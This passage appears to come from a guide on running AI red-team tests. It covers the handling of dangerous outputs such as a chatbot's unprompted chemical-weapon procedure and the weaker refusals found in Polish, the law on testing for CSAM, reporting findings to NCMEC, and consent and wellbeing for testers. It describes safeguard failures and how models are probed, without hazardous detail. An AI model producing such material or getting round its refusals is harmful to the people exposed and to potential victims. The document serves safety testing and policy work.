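Contestants in these programmes work from set questions, so they can show how far a safeguard has failed without inventing new dangerous ones. The sponsor is paying for dangerous answers to those questions, so it makes no sense to stop at the first one. Contestants should stop when the model produces dangerous material outside the set questions. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement for the GPT-5.5 bounty covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications, but the public terms of both companies' programmes don't explain how to store or delete the answers. Those instructions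 may be in the agreements that contestants sign. If they aren't, contestants could have answers to forbidden questions on their home computers without breaking any published rule.

Handing a finding to a cleared team takes time. Atanda and colleagues expect the first form in their biosecurity research framework to take under 30 minutes and the second about an hour, but researchers may submit the second up to eight weeks after a project starts. That pace may suit a laboratory study, but it would be too slow for a fault in a live product, and in a two-week exercise the team's assessment could arrive after the launch. An organiser should book the specialists for the dates of the test and agree how quickly they will give a first opinion.

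The loss of independence is harder to fix. The cleared team often works for the developer, which would benefit if the output were found harmless, and secrecy prevents outsiders from checking. As early as 2023, Anthropic wanted impartial third parties to run national security tests, with safeguards for sensitive information. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that self-regulation can fall short and include an independent review body in their framework. Tech Policy Press' *No Safety Without Standards* adds that red-teaming standards should address how to hold companies accountable for fixing problems, as well as how much to publish.

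An organiser can recover some of that independence by including on the cleared team at least one person who doesn't work for the developer and is allowed to record a dissent. The tester should receive a written summary of the outcome, without the hazardous detail, and a way to ask for a second opinion. The final report can also give the number of dangerous outputs, how many the team confirmed and how many the developer has fixed, since none of these figures would help an attacker much.

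### From first output to handover

Suppose a tester is working on the pharmacy chain's chatbot on Thursday 12 November. She is a retired nurse, assigned to play a worried carer. She asks in Polish about a relative's tablets, and at 14:12 the chatbot replies with what looks like a procedure for making a chemical weapon. She hadn't asked for anything like it and doesn't know whether the procedure would work.

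Chemical weapons are on her list of triggers, so she sends nothing more. She would like to know whether the same question in English gets the same reply, but she leaves that to the reviewers. She takes no screenshot and looks nothing up. Her record reads:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:12, 12 November 2026 |
| Version | Snapshot of 2 November; system instructions version 17; Polish |
| Conversation | 0483 |
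| Category | Chemical |
| Why it seemed dangerous | Ordered steps towards hurting many people, in reply to an ordinary question about tablets |
| Copies made | None |

At 14:16 the tester phones the contact on her card and gives the conversation number, without describing the procedure. The contact isn't a chemist and has no need to read the conversation, so she locks it without opening it, leaving access only to two named specialists at the model's supplier. She moves the tester to an assignment about customer privacy and tells the other testers nothing, since a hint would encourage them to look.

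The pharmacy's chatbot hasn't launched, but other companies may already have live products built on the same model, so the contact phones the supplier's duty specialist instead of waiting for the weekly meeting. At 14:50 the specialist confirms in writing that he has the record and can open the conversation. From then on, he is responsible for finding out how serious the failure is.

He and his colleague spend Friday on the supplier's set questions about chemical weapons, in Polish and English. They conclude that the procedure would have failed at a central step. They also find that the model's refusals are much weaker in Polish, which affects every product that uses the model. Nobody tells the tester which step was wrong. On Monday the contact sends her a short message saying that the failure was real, that the supplier is working on the Polish safeguards, and that she may go back to asking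 about tablets.

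## What does the law allow when testing for child sexual abuse material?

A tester who deliberately gets a model to make a sexual image of a child may commit a crime as soon as the image appears, even if she is trying to stop others from making one. Producing or possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) can itself be an offence, whereas for most other dangerous outputs the law is mainly concerned with what people do with them.

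Good intentions protect testers less than they might expect, because criminal law separates intent from motive. In the leading American case on AI images, prosecutors charged a man with "knowingly" producing, distributing and possessing them. A tester who asks for such an image to improve a filter also knows what she is asking for. Her motive might persuade a prosecutor not to charge her or a judge to be lenient, but those decisions are at their discretion. The developer's written permission doesn't protect her either, because a company can't authorise a crime.

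### Federal law in the United States

Two sets of federal law apply. The CSAM statutes cover visual depictions of a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct, including photographs of real children, images altered to look like an identifiable child, and computer-generated images that a viewer couldn't tell from a photograph of a real child. The child-obscenity statute, 18 U.S.C. 1466A, also covers drawings and cartoons, and the child doesn't have to be real. But under its main provisions the government must prove that the image is obscene, which the CSAM statutes don't require. An image is obscene, roughly, if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

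A photorealistic image from an AI model can fall under both laws. Neither covers plain text, though general obscenity law may. Both have a narrow defence for someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly reports or destroys them without showing them to anyone but the police. This defence may help a tester who comes across an image by accident, but it does not apply to a charge of producing one.

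The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the obscenity statute in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, decided on 25 August 2026. According to the government, Anderegg used the image generator Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make hundreds of sexual images of children who don't exist, and sent such material to a minor. The court held that the government could not prosecute him for possessing the images at home. It followed a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects the private possession of obscene material in the home, and a 2002 decision that refused to treat virtual images like records of real abuse. A 1990 decision still lets governments ban the possession of sexual images of real children, even in the home.

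This ruling leaves the charges of production, distribution and transfer in place, so it is not permission to test at home, though a tester could easily misread it that way. A tester who generated an image at home and sent it to her manager could face charges of production and distribution. In El Espectador's *Corte de EE. UU. avala guardar en casa imágenes de abuso infantil*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, similarly says that prosecutors can still charge people who produce such images, download them from someone else or take them out of the house. The ruling also binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

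The government conceded that none of Anderegg's images showed a real child or could be linked to one. A tester can seldom be sure of that, because she doesn't know whose photographs the model was trained on. El Espectador reports that the judges recognised that training on real abuse images could undermine the idea that a virtual image has no victim, but they had no evidence on the point. Two of the three judges wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court to revisit the 2002 decision, so even the limited protection for home possession may not last.

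### Is there an exemption for testers?

In September 2025, when Mithani (2025) surveyed the law in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, no federal exemption protected companies or researchers testing whether a model could produce CSAM. The Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith security research does not protect them either, since it concerns a computer-fraud statute.

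The gap still appears to be open. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on 3 August, lists only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 on intimate images published without consent. The tracker is selective, so Congress may have passed others.

Two bills that sound relevant would not protect a tester. BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) describes a bill that would shield approved cloud companies that store CSAM for police and prosecutors. It reached its second chamber in May 2026. Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse* describes a bill that would protect companies that follow its guidelines on removing such material from training data. An organiser who hears that Congress has passed "an AI child-safety immunity" should check whose acts it covers.

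Some states have gone further. Arkansas, for example, included an exception for adversarial testing in its law on possessing CSAM. But as Mithani points out, a state exception gives no protection from the stricter federal laws. The Arkansas exception also doesn't apply in other states, where the server or the person reviewing the results may be. A state exception therefore removes the risk of prosecution by that state, but it is a poor basis for a test that would otherwise be illegal.

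### British law and the new testing defence

*Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) explains that the United Kingdom has no equivalent of the constitutional protection that Anderegg relied on. British law has also covered realistic synthetic images since a 1994 amendment to the main statute, long before image generators existed. The amendment added "pseudo-photographs", meaning images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. The table lists the offences in England and Wales that a tester is most likely to run into.

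| What the test leaves behind | Offence | In force? |
|---|---|---|
| A photorealistic image that the tester made or shared | Protection of Children Act 1978, section 1 | Yes |
| The same image, kept on a computer | Criminal Justice Act 1988, section 160 | Yes |
| A drawing or cartoon-like image, kept | Coroners and Justice Act 2009, section 62 | Yes |
| Written advice on sexually abusing children, kept | Serious Crime Act 2015, section 69 | Yes; an extension to advice on making images is not |
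| A model that someone has adapted to make such images | Sexual Offences Act 2003, new section 46A | Not by late August 2026 |

In Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the criminal lawyer Daniel Jackson suggests that it may be unclear which offence applies to highly realistic images that still look slightly artificial. This uncertainty doesn't help a tester, because the likely alternatives are all crimes.

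Even a chatbot that produces only text could create illegal output. If a tester saves a transcript that contains guidance on abusing a child, the offence of possessing written advice could apply.

The offence of making or possessing a CSAM image generator will carry up to five years in prison. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), it targets offenders who optimise models to create CSAM and will not criminalise AI developers. A red team could still come close to committing the offence if it modified a model to find out how easily an offender could make it produce CSAM. The offence includes a defence for people who prove they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but a tester who relied on it would have to convince a court after being charged.

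Parliament has provided a safer route, but testers don't seem able to use it yet. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and section 111 came into force on 29 June. The defence itself will exist only once regulations are made, and none appear to have been made so far. Before treating any test as lawful, an organiser should look for regulations under section 111 and an authorisation in its own name.

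The Act lets the Secretary of State choose the testers and doesn't specify what kinds of organisation qualify. Ministers had technology firms and child-safety charities in mind when they announced the plan in November 2025, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. Later that month, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson presented the amendments to the House of Lords as a defence for "authorised persons" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). A freelance tester or a university group might qualify, but the Act doesn't entitle them to authorisation.

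The purpose of the work must also be either to investigate whether someone may have made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or to test whether people could use a technology to do so. Ordinary red-teaming of a general chatbot would have the second purpose.

Ministers widened the list of offences as the bill went through Parliament. Lord Hanson wrote to Lord Davies of Gower that the earlier version covered testing for CSAM, and that the new one would add advice on grooming, extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. The final list covers every offence in the table and counterparts in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

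The list omits at least one offence that might cover a realistic output. Section 107 of the same Act will ban pornographic images that appear to show real people in sexual activity when one of them is, or pretends to be, under 16. That offence was not in force by late August either, and it has its own defence of "legitimate reason". The Secretary of State can easily add it to the list by regulations, but a company applying for authorisation should ask about the omission.

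Under the Act, the regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation and allow the Secretary of State to change, suspend or withdraw it. They may also make it a crime, punishable with a fine, to breach a condition, and require testers to pay fees to recover the government's costs. The conditions have not yet been written. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports plans for a group to work on protecting sensitive data, preventing leaks and supporting the researchers.

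The details of the regulations matter. An authorisation could, for example, cover a whole company or only named employees, and it could require them to delete the images at once or keep them for inspection. The regulations can't change American law, so a British tester with a valid authorisation could still get into legal trouble by running the test on a server in Virginia.

### Who is liable in Germany?

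A developer may also worry about being liable when a user or tester produces CSAM with its model. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger et al., 2026) examines this question under German law. The legal team included two public prosecutors who specialise in cybercrime. Two computer scientists wrote a basic scenario in which a user deliberately generates realistic CSAM. The researchers then varied features of the model, such as its purpose, how the developer publishes it and the filters around it.

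An analysis of German criminal law found that liability depends mainly on whether someone acted deliberately. The law applies to people, not companies, so the person at risk is an independent developer, a researcher or a company's legal representative. The user who generates the image is normally the main offender. The person responsible for the model may be liable for assisting, depending on factors such as their technical expertise, the quality of content moderation and whether the product makes sharing easy.

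Acting deliberately can include conditional intent, which roughly means seeing that a result is possible and accepting it. This gives developers a reason to avoid testing. If a red team warns that a model could probably produce CSAM and the company releases it unchanged, the person in charge will find it harder to claim that they never thought of the misuse. But weak moderation can also count against that person, so avoiding tests is not safe either, and it is more sensible to test lawfully and act on the results.

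Mojica-Hanke and colleagues don't analyse a red-teamer's position, but in their scenario she would be in the same position as the user, because she also intends to generate the image. Germany makes exceptions for some official and professional duties. A German lawyer would need to determine whether one covers a particular test before it starts.

### Tests that avoid the material

Because of these laws, developers mostly have to rely on proxy tests, which are lawful tests that give indirect evidence of whether a model can produce the illegal material. Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, bases one such test on compositionality, a model's ability to combine things it has learned separately. If a model can make ordinary pictures of children and nude pictures of adults, Thorn infers that it can also make sexual pictures of children. A tester can check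 the first two abilities separately, without asking for the combination.

The inference is a useful warning, particularly before release, when the developer can still remove one of the abilities. The obvious method is to filter the training data so that the model sees few children or no nudity. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, is on a team studying how well this works. She gave Mithani a preliminary result from a model whose training data had been automatically filtered to remove one concept, such as images of children. The filter removed about 94% of the relevant data, but the model could still produce a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses.

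The proxy let the researchers examine the combination directly without breaking any law. The result suggests that a developer can't treat a filtered dataset as proof of safety, since the remaining 6% may be enough. It doesn't show how often a model trained on filtered data would produce CSAM, or whether a more complete filter would work. Glasses are also common in ordinary photographs, so that combination may have been unusually easy for the model. The team had not finished its work when Redmiles described it.

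Even a perfect test of separate abilities would not test the product's safeguards. Two image generators could get the same results on Thorn's test even if one blocks every attempt to combine the abilities and the other blocks none.

The reverse error is also possible, because a model might fail at one of the separate tasks when a tester tries it but still manage the combination for an offender who has spent weeks learning its weaknesses. Pfefferkorn describes American red-teamers as working "with one hand tied behind their backs" against people who don't accept the same limits.

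If a tester requests an illegal image expecting a filter to block it, and the filter fails, the tester has made the image. Even if the filter works, prosecutors may be able to charge an attempt. A proxy test has to be lawful whatever the model produces, so a qualified lawyer should approve it on the assumption that every safeguard will fail.

David Rust-Smith, who works on machine learning at Thorn, told Mithani that when one of its models performs badly, his team has to wait for feedback from partners authorised to store and review CSAM. He said Thorn would do more red-teaming if it could, but it isn't clear which parts of the work are legally risky. In the United States, the only group with federal authorisation to handle the material is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which also receives the reports that companies must make.

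### Should the law protect testers?

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a short law with a narrow safe harbour, so that technology companies could test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. She has also considered weaker options. The Justice Department could publish a letter promising not to prosecute, or the president could issue an executive order, but a later administration could withdraw either one. A private agreement with the department might work for one developer, but not for the whole industry.

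Companies' existing promises strengthen her case. In 2024, companies including Meta, Microsoft and the model-sharing site Civitai committed to Thorn's safety principles, which include red-teaming for AI-generated CSAM. Anthropic told Mithani that in-house experts do such testing, but didn't explain how. The companies have therefore committed to work that they can't fully carry out, or even discuss openly, without legal risk. A government report commissioned under President Biden also acknowledged the legal barriers.

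In December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X got Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. This made the debate more urgent, because Grok was a mainstream product and people were misusing it in public. It weakened the argument that a safe harbour for large companies would make little difference because the problem lay mainly with offenders who ran specially adapted models on their own computers.

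The episode is weaker evidence that the law had prevented adequate testing. A developer can test whether an image editor will undress someone in a photograph by using pictures of adults who have agreed to the test. If the editor does so, and can also edit pictures of children, Thorn's inference gives the developer enough reason to delay the launch. A safe harbour wouldn't make companies run the tests that are already legal, but it would help them answer later questions, such as whether a repaired filter blocks actual child sexual abuse material.

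The main fear about a safe harbour is that offenders would pose as safety workers to make CSAM with impunity. To prevent this, Pfefferkorn proposes protecting only people whom a particular company employs or has under contract. This would exclude someone who invents a research project after the police find images on his laptop. It would do less to stop an offender who gets a job on a red team or sets up his own company, so a law would also need to require background checks, a secure place to work and a record of every test. The British approach is better in this respect because the government has to authorise testers and can withdraw that permission.

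Limiting protection to employees and contractors would leave independent researchers exposed to criminal charges, when they already have the least protection from account bans and lawsuits. That would be a serious flaw for most kinds of testing, but it is probably worth accepting for CSAM. Each additional person allowed to produce the material creates another chance of a leak, and outsiders can still run proxy tests and publish the results. An expert charity or university group could work under contract, provided the contract lets it report to a regulator if the developer ignores its findings.

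The other objection, which Pfefferkorn has met in Washington, is that making red-teaming safer for AI companies just helps "Big Tech", which Congress ought to punish. Large firms would benefit most, because they can afford specialist staff and secure rooms, and Britain's fees may favour them too. But refusing the exemption doesn't punish them much. It gives them an excuse for knowing less about their products than offenders do, which harms the children in the pictures.

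A better answer to the objection is to limit the protection to the test itself, so that a company that found a fault and released the model anyway could not use the safe harbour to defend the release. Pfefferkorn's preferred precedent is the REPORT Act of 2024, a short law that made companies keep their reports to NCMEC for longer. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent, which suggests that a modest child-safety bill can pass even when Congress is divided over AI.

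Until such a law exists, most briefings should forbid the test. The pharmacy's briefing might read: "Do not try to produce sexual material involving anyone under 18, in words or pictures, for any reason, including to check whether a filter works. Nobody at this company can give you permission. If such material appears anyway, stop and use the child-safety number on your card."

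## How should a child-safety finding be reported?

A tester who comes across sexual material involving a child should phone a named child-safety contact and keep the material out of the ordinary findings queue, which is designed to spread information. If a tester attaches a screenshot there, the tracker emails it to everyone on the project, an engineer may forward the ticket to a colleague, and the nightly backup saves another copy. Sharing this widely is useful for ordinary findings, but each copy of an illegal image may be another offence, and more people have to see it.

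Putting the image in a zip file or linking to it doesn't remove the legal risk. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) explains that US Justice Department guidance treats data that can be converted into an image as equivalent to the image. Ofcom, the UK's online-safety regulator, takes a similar view and also includes links to such material.

The engineers who read the queue couldn't do much with the image anyway. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that US law generally bars AI developers from viewing CSAM or training on it, with a few limited exceptions. Hotlines such as NCMEC and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation may hold it, but only law enforcement may generate it, so NCMEC can't rerun a tester's prompt to check whether a fix has worked.

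### The separate route

The Tech Coalition, an industry body whose 60 member companies work together against online child sexual exploitation, published a guide to this kind of testing in July. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) recommends setting up policies and reporting pathways in advance, because a test can produce reportable content that nobody was looking for. It leaves the steps to each company. The following route would fit on the back of the stop-and-document card:

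1. Never try to produce sexual material involving a child, in words or pictures.
2. If it appears anyway, stop. Do not regenerate it, enlarge it or ask the model about it.
3. Make no copy and show nobody, even for a second opinion. Do not delete the conversation.
4. Phone the child-safety contact or the deputy. Give the time and the conversation number.
5. The contact locks the conversation and halts any script that might produce more.
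6. The contact adds a text-only placeholder to the main tracker.
7. Trained staff decide whether to report the material, and to whom, and record their reasons.

For the pharmacy's chatbot, the placeholder might read: "Restricted finding 7. Snapshot of 2 November. Received 10:40, 13 November. Owner: child-safety lead. Open." It leaves out the prompt, which may itself be sexualised text and would show readers how to reproduce the output. The conversation number stays in the contact's own record, so colleagues can't open the conversation from the placeholder. But without an entry in the main tracker, the people deciding on the launch might not know that a serious finding was still open.

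The tester doesn't decide whether to report a finding, because deciding would require her to study the image. Her guess that it is "only AI" shouldn't affect the decision either. Traverse Legal's *Does My AI Company Have to Report Illegal Content?* recommends training engineering, security, legal and customer-support staff in the reporting process before the first incident, so that reporting doesn't depend on one person's judgment. Engineers can repair the fault using a written description and lawful proxy tests, much as Anthropic's staff worked from the government's list of nuclear warning signs.

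### Who must report in the United States?

Federal law puts the duty to report on companies that count as "providers", not on individual testers. Under section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, a provider must report an apparent CSAM offence to NCMEC's CyberTipline "as soon as reasonably possible" after it has actual knowledge of the facts. The Code's *Definitions* limit "provider" to electronic communication services and remote computing services, which are roughly companies that carry people's messages, or that store or process data for the public.

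The law sets no deadline in hours, so the organiser should set one, such as the end of the same day. Providers don't have to search for the material, and they largely decide what to include in a report. A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $600,000 the first time, or up to $850,000 if it has at least 100 million monthly users. For later failures, those limits rise to $850,000 and $1 million.

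Congress set those fines in the REPORT Act, or *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024). The previous limits were $150,000 and $300,000. The Act also requires providers to report child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors, and to preserve what they report for one year instead of 90 days. Mithani cites Stanford research that found police struggled to pursue cases because companies kept the material so briefly.

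The one-year preservation period starts when the provider submits the report. A developer that reports an image and then deletes the test log as a precaution would break the rule. A provider may keep the material for longer to prevent or reduce child exploitation. While it holds the material, it must store it securely, in line with NIST's cybersecurity framework, and limit staff access to what preservation requires. Another section of the U.S. Code requires providers to minimise the number of employees who can see reported images and to destroy the images permanently if the police ask.

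### Does the duty cover a company's own tests?

Section 2258A makes no exception for tests. The Tech Coalition states that companies must report illegal content found during red teaming to NCMEC or the relevant authority. Kale and colleagues say that both AI developers and hosting platforms have reporting duties.

The safer policy is to report photorealistic images from tests and explain how they arose, although the duty to report may not always apply. A contractor that only tests other companies' models may not be a provider, and the same could be true of a laboratory with no public service. A lawyer could also argue that an accidental image isn't evidence of an offence, since nobody knowingly made it. But the duty depends on whether there is an *apparent* violation, and a company that decides for itself that there was no offence, and tells no one, takes a large risk to save a little work.

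The federal duty to report is less clear for drawings and cartoons, because the list of offences in section 2258A omits the child-obscenity statute that covers them. A company may not have to report such an image even if it is illegal. Testers should still phone the contact about it and leave the classification to the lawyers.

A company that reports the image gives the authorities evidence that its own staff produced it. Congress has limited providers' liability for reporting, storing and handling CSAM, but that protection doesn't cover deliberately making it. The company therefore needs to be able to show that it had forbidden the attempt, which is another reason to put the rule in the briefing and have testers sign it.

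### Outside testers and testers in the UK

An outside tester should follow the same first steps and phone the developer's child-safety contact. If the developer has no such contact or nobody answers, she can report to NCMEC's CyberTipline, which also takes reports from the public. She should describe in words what happened, when, and on which product, without attaching the file. The REPORT Act protects people who send NCMEC images of themselves as minors, and representatives who do so for them, but it doesn't extend that protection to testers. The image may still be in her account history or browser, so she should speak to a lawyer that day, before deleting anything. Any confidentiality agreement she signs should state that it doesn't stop her from reporting.

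British testers need the same ban on deliberate attempts for now, because the new testing defence isn't yet in operation. If the material appears by accident, they should phone the contact, who can report it to the Internet Watch Foundation or the police. Mai and colleagues summarise the Online Safety Act as requiring search services and services where users share content to take reasonable steps to remove illegal material once they know of it. That duty offers little guidance on an image that exists only in a private test log. Before the test, a company should ask its lawyer which authority to call and put the number on the contact's card.

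If the pharmacy's model supplier is in California, it may also have to report the finding to NCMEC in the United States, even though the tester was in Leeds. The pharmacy's contact should phone the supplier's child-safety team with the conversation number and send no image. The contract should name the company that files the report. Otherwise, each company may assume the other has filed it.

### Images, sexualised text and grooming

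Testers should have one number to call, but the person who answers will need to handle different kinds of output differently. Thorn's *The Importance of Child Safety Red Teaming for Your AI Company*, which advertises a testing service, lists CSAM, sextortion material (sexual images used for blackmail) and grooming conversations as separate misuses of AI. The table gives a suggested route for each kind of output, with a separate row for cases that involve a real child.

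| What appeared | Who may see it | Report outside the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual image or video of a child | Trained child-safety staff, and only if they must | Yes: NCMEC in the US, the hotline or police in the UK |
| Sexualised text about an invented child | The legal contact and one specialist | Depends on the text; a lawyer decides |
| Grooming scenario in which everyone is invented | Testers assigned to it and child-safety specialists | Usually not |
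| Signs that a real child is being abused or groomed | The child-safety lead | Yes, at once; call the police if a child may be in danger |

A failure that produces text is easier to fix than one that produces an image, because a specialist can usually read the text and tell the engineers what went wrong. The text still belongs in a restricted store, because some of it may be illegal to keep.

A chatbot can assist or engage in grooming without using explicit words. It might help an adult write friendly messages to a 12-year-old, or flirt with a user who has said she is 12. Once a lawyer has approved the plan, an organiser can have trained specialists test for this with invented people and non-sexual messages. These testers need their own stopping rule, because having to phone the contact whenever a conversation looks like grooming would end the test almost immediately. They should record findings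 in a restricted tracker and call the child-safety number if the text turns sexual or a real person seems to be involved.

### Marking a report as a test

Police normally use a CyberTipline report to find a suspect and perhaps rescue a child. If a developer reports a test output without saying it came from a test, an investigator may see an illegal image and an account name and start looking for the tester.

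According to the Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025*, members that build models created a reporting template for this situation. It makes clear that the image came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim, which helps NCMEC and the police decide what to investigate first. A second template, for other AI-generated CSAM, records details such as the prompts, the outputs and whether anyone shared the material on other platforms.

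The July guide describes the testing template but doesn't include it. A company without a copy can put the same facts in the CyberTipline form's free-text box, for example: "Our own staff produced this file by accident during an authorised test on 13 November. No customer requested or received it. We have not established whether it resembles a real child." A December 2025 amendment noted in the U.S. Code requires NCMEC to pass any supplemental data in a report on to the police.

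The last sentence of that example matters because a case with "no typical victim" can still have a victim. In Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act*, Riana Pfefferkorn reports that one platform employee found it extremely difficult, even with a lot of effort, to tell whether an AI image was wholly synthetic or based on a real child. Companies also fear that police will give low priority to an image labelled as AI when the child is real and needs help. Staff should say where the file came from and leave the question of identity to investigators.

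Labelling is hard on moderators at ordinary platforms, because they may have to look at a horrible image for longer to judge whether it is real. A red team can avoid most of this, since the test log shows that the model made the file. The log also makes it harder for an employee to produce such images deliberately and pass them off as a test. Whoever files the report should check that the account, time and assignment match before using the testing label.

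### What 1.5 million reports contained

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives the number of CyberTipline reports connected with generative AI as 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's breakdown for 2025 shows that the more than twentyfold rise in reports from 2024 to 2025 doesn't reflect an equal rise in the production of AI-generated CSAM.

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number |
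|---|---|
| Reports from Amazon AI Services, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| Users who used AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, with no text prompt included | More than 145,000 |
| Some connection with AI, but too little information to say what | More than 133,000 |
| Users who tried to generate CSAM by uploading a file and writing prompts | More than 30,000 |
| CSAM that companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
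| Users who generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | More than 3,000 |

The rounded figures add up to about 1.43 million. Fewer than 1 in 200 of the year's reports were classified as involving users who had generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM. About 40% of the non-Amazon reports in the table didn't contain enough information for NCMEC to tell how AI was used.

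The confusion began with the 485,000 AI-related reports that companies sent in the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn describes how newspapers and a Senate press release took these reports as evidence of large numbers of AI-generated images. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Amazon had been scanning its training data for matches with known CSAM. According to Amazon, none of the reported files were AI-generated. It had also set its scanner to flag doubtful matches, so many of the files may not have been CSAM.

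All these reports looked alike because the form had a single checkbox marked "Generative AI". A company might tick it for a new AI image, an old photograph in a training set, or a written request that produced nothing. Pfefferkorn blames NCMEC for the form and Amazon for explaining so little. NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of a multi-year overhaul of its reporting systems, but that reports would only be as good as the information companies chose to give. In a July 2026 paper, published after the misunderstanding was corrected, Kale and colleagues still cite more than 440,000 reports "of AI-generated material" for the same six months.

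NCMEC has no category for red-teaming, so it could have counted a developer's test image among the cases of users generating CSAM or among the reports it couldn't interpret. The number of test reports is probably small, but the Amazon case shows how one company with an automated process can distort a national statistic. A scripted test of an image generator should therefore stop as soon as a filter flags possible CSAM, and a person should write the explanation that goes with the report.

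Companies can't rely on NCMEC to add missing labels either. From 2023 through 2025, its staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent them in had labelled just over 11,000. Each file that NCMEC has to sort takes time away from reports in which a child may be in danger.

### What developers have promised and disclosed

Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human wrote the Safety by Design principles, which several large developers committed to in 2024. The Tech Coalition's *Transparency reporting for generative AI* summarises the principles' three parts. Developers should address child-safety risks while they build and train a model, release it only after evaluating it for child safety, and keep responding to new risks afterwards. Thorn also encourages companies to publish regular progress reports.

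The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since published a safety protocol with Thorn. According to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the protocol is meant to guide how developers, and the platforms that host their models, act on what testing reveals. It covers safer design, monitoring, access controls and responses to misuse, and lists unsolved problems such as reliably detecting CSAM in training data. The protocol doesn't authorise anyone to generate CSAM. AISI is separately helping the Home Office design the conditions for authorised testing.

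There is little public evidence of what laboratories do. In the Tech Coalition's 2025 survey, 25 of the 57 responding members said they used red teaming in their child-safety work, though some of the others may have no AI model to test. Kale and colleagues found that developers report either testing proxy concepts or avoiding this kind of testing, and that they usually publish only general descriptions of their safeguards. On a page promoting Thorn's service, an OpenAI child-safety manager praises Thorn as a partner in assessing OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* calls for better CyberTipline reports and a safe harbour for good-faith efforts to prevent CSAM.

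Some of this secrecy is justified, because details of a failed safeguard would help offenders. The steps a tester follows after an accidental output would be of little use to offenders, so a developer could publish them with the phone numbers removed. It could also publish how many reports it sent to NCMEC from tests, separately from those about users and training data, as the Tech Coalition recommends.

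## What should testers be told about the effects of the work on them?

Child-safety rules keep most testers away from the worst images, but a tester may still spend her days reading threats, hate speech and advice on suicide that she has worked to make the model produce. Informed consent means she understands this beforehand, accepts it freely and can later change her mind.

A warning that "some content may be sensitive" gives a tester too little information to decide whether to do the work. Someone whose brother killed himself might not mind reading racist jokes all week but refuse to read one message about overdoses. The organiser should list the kinds of material, estimate from a trial run how often each will appear, and specify whether it will be text, pictures, sound or video. Content moderators, who review what people post online, find recordings much more upsetting with the sound on,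 according to *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025).

Plain descriptions of the work will probably deter some testers, but mostly those who would have regretted signing up. *Worker Discretion Advised* (Qian, Suh and colleagues, 2025) reports on design sessions with 15 people who write tasks for crowdworkers, 11 crowdworkers and three representatives of crowdwork platforms. The workers wanted clear, specific warnings, while task writers could fear that the detail would deter people. A more serious concern is that some warnings make people anxious in advance, especially those with past trauma, as Qian and colleagues note from research on social media. A factual list of categories, without vivid examples, should limit this anxiety.

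A tester should also be able to refuse a category or stop a session without losing pay. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, worked with 20 red-teamers in South Korea. They mentioned offensive content in the recruitment notice, explained the consent form aloud on the day, and guaranteed full payment to anyone who stopped early. One person stopped ten minutes before the end. Paying testers per finished task or per successful attack undermines such a guarantee, because a tester who stops earns less.

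In the pharmacy chain's privacy test, testers have to write as an abusive former partner. The consent form might read: "You will play a man trying to find out what medicines his former partner takes. The whole test is in text. You will write controlling messages in most conversations. In our trial run, about one reply in 50 mentioned overdose or self-harm. You may refuse this assignment, or stop at any time, on full pay and without giving a reason. You can call an independent counsellor for free until three months after the test. She will not tell us who calls."

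### Reading harmful text and having to write it

The pharmacy's assignment would strain testers even if the chatbot refused every request. A moderator looks at what other people have made, but a red-teamer has to think like an abuser, put those thoughts into words, record the chatbot's replies and start again. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem (2024)* calls the talent this requires an "antagonistic imagination".

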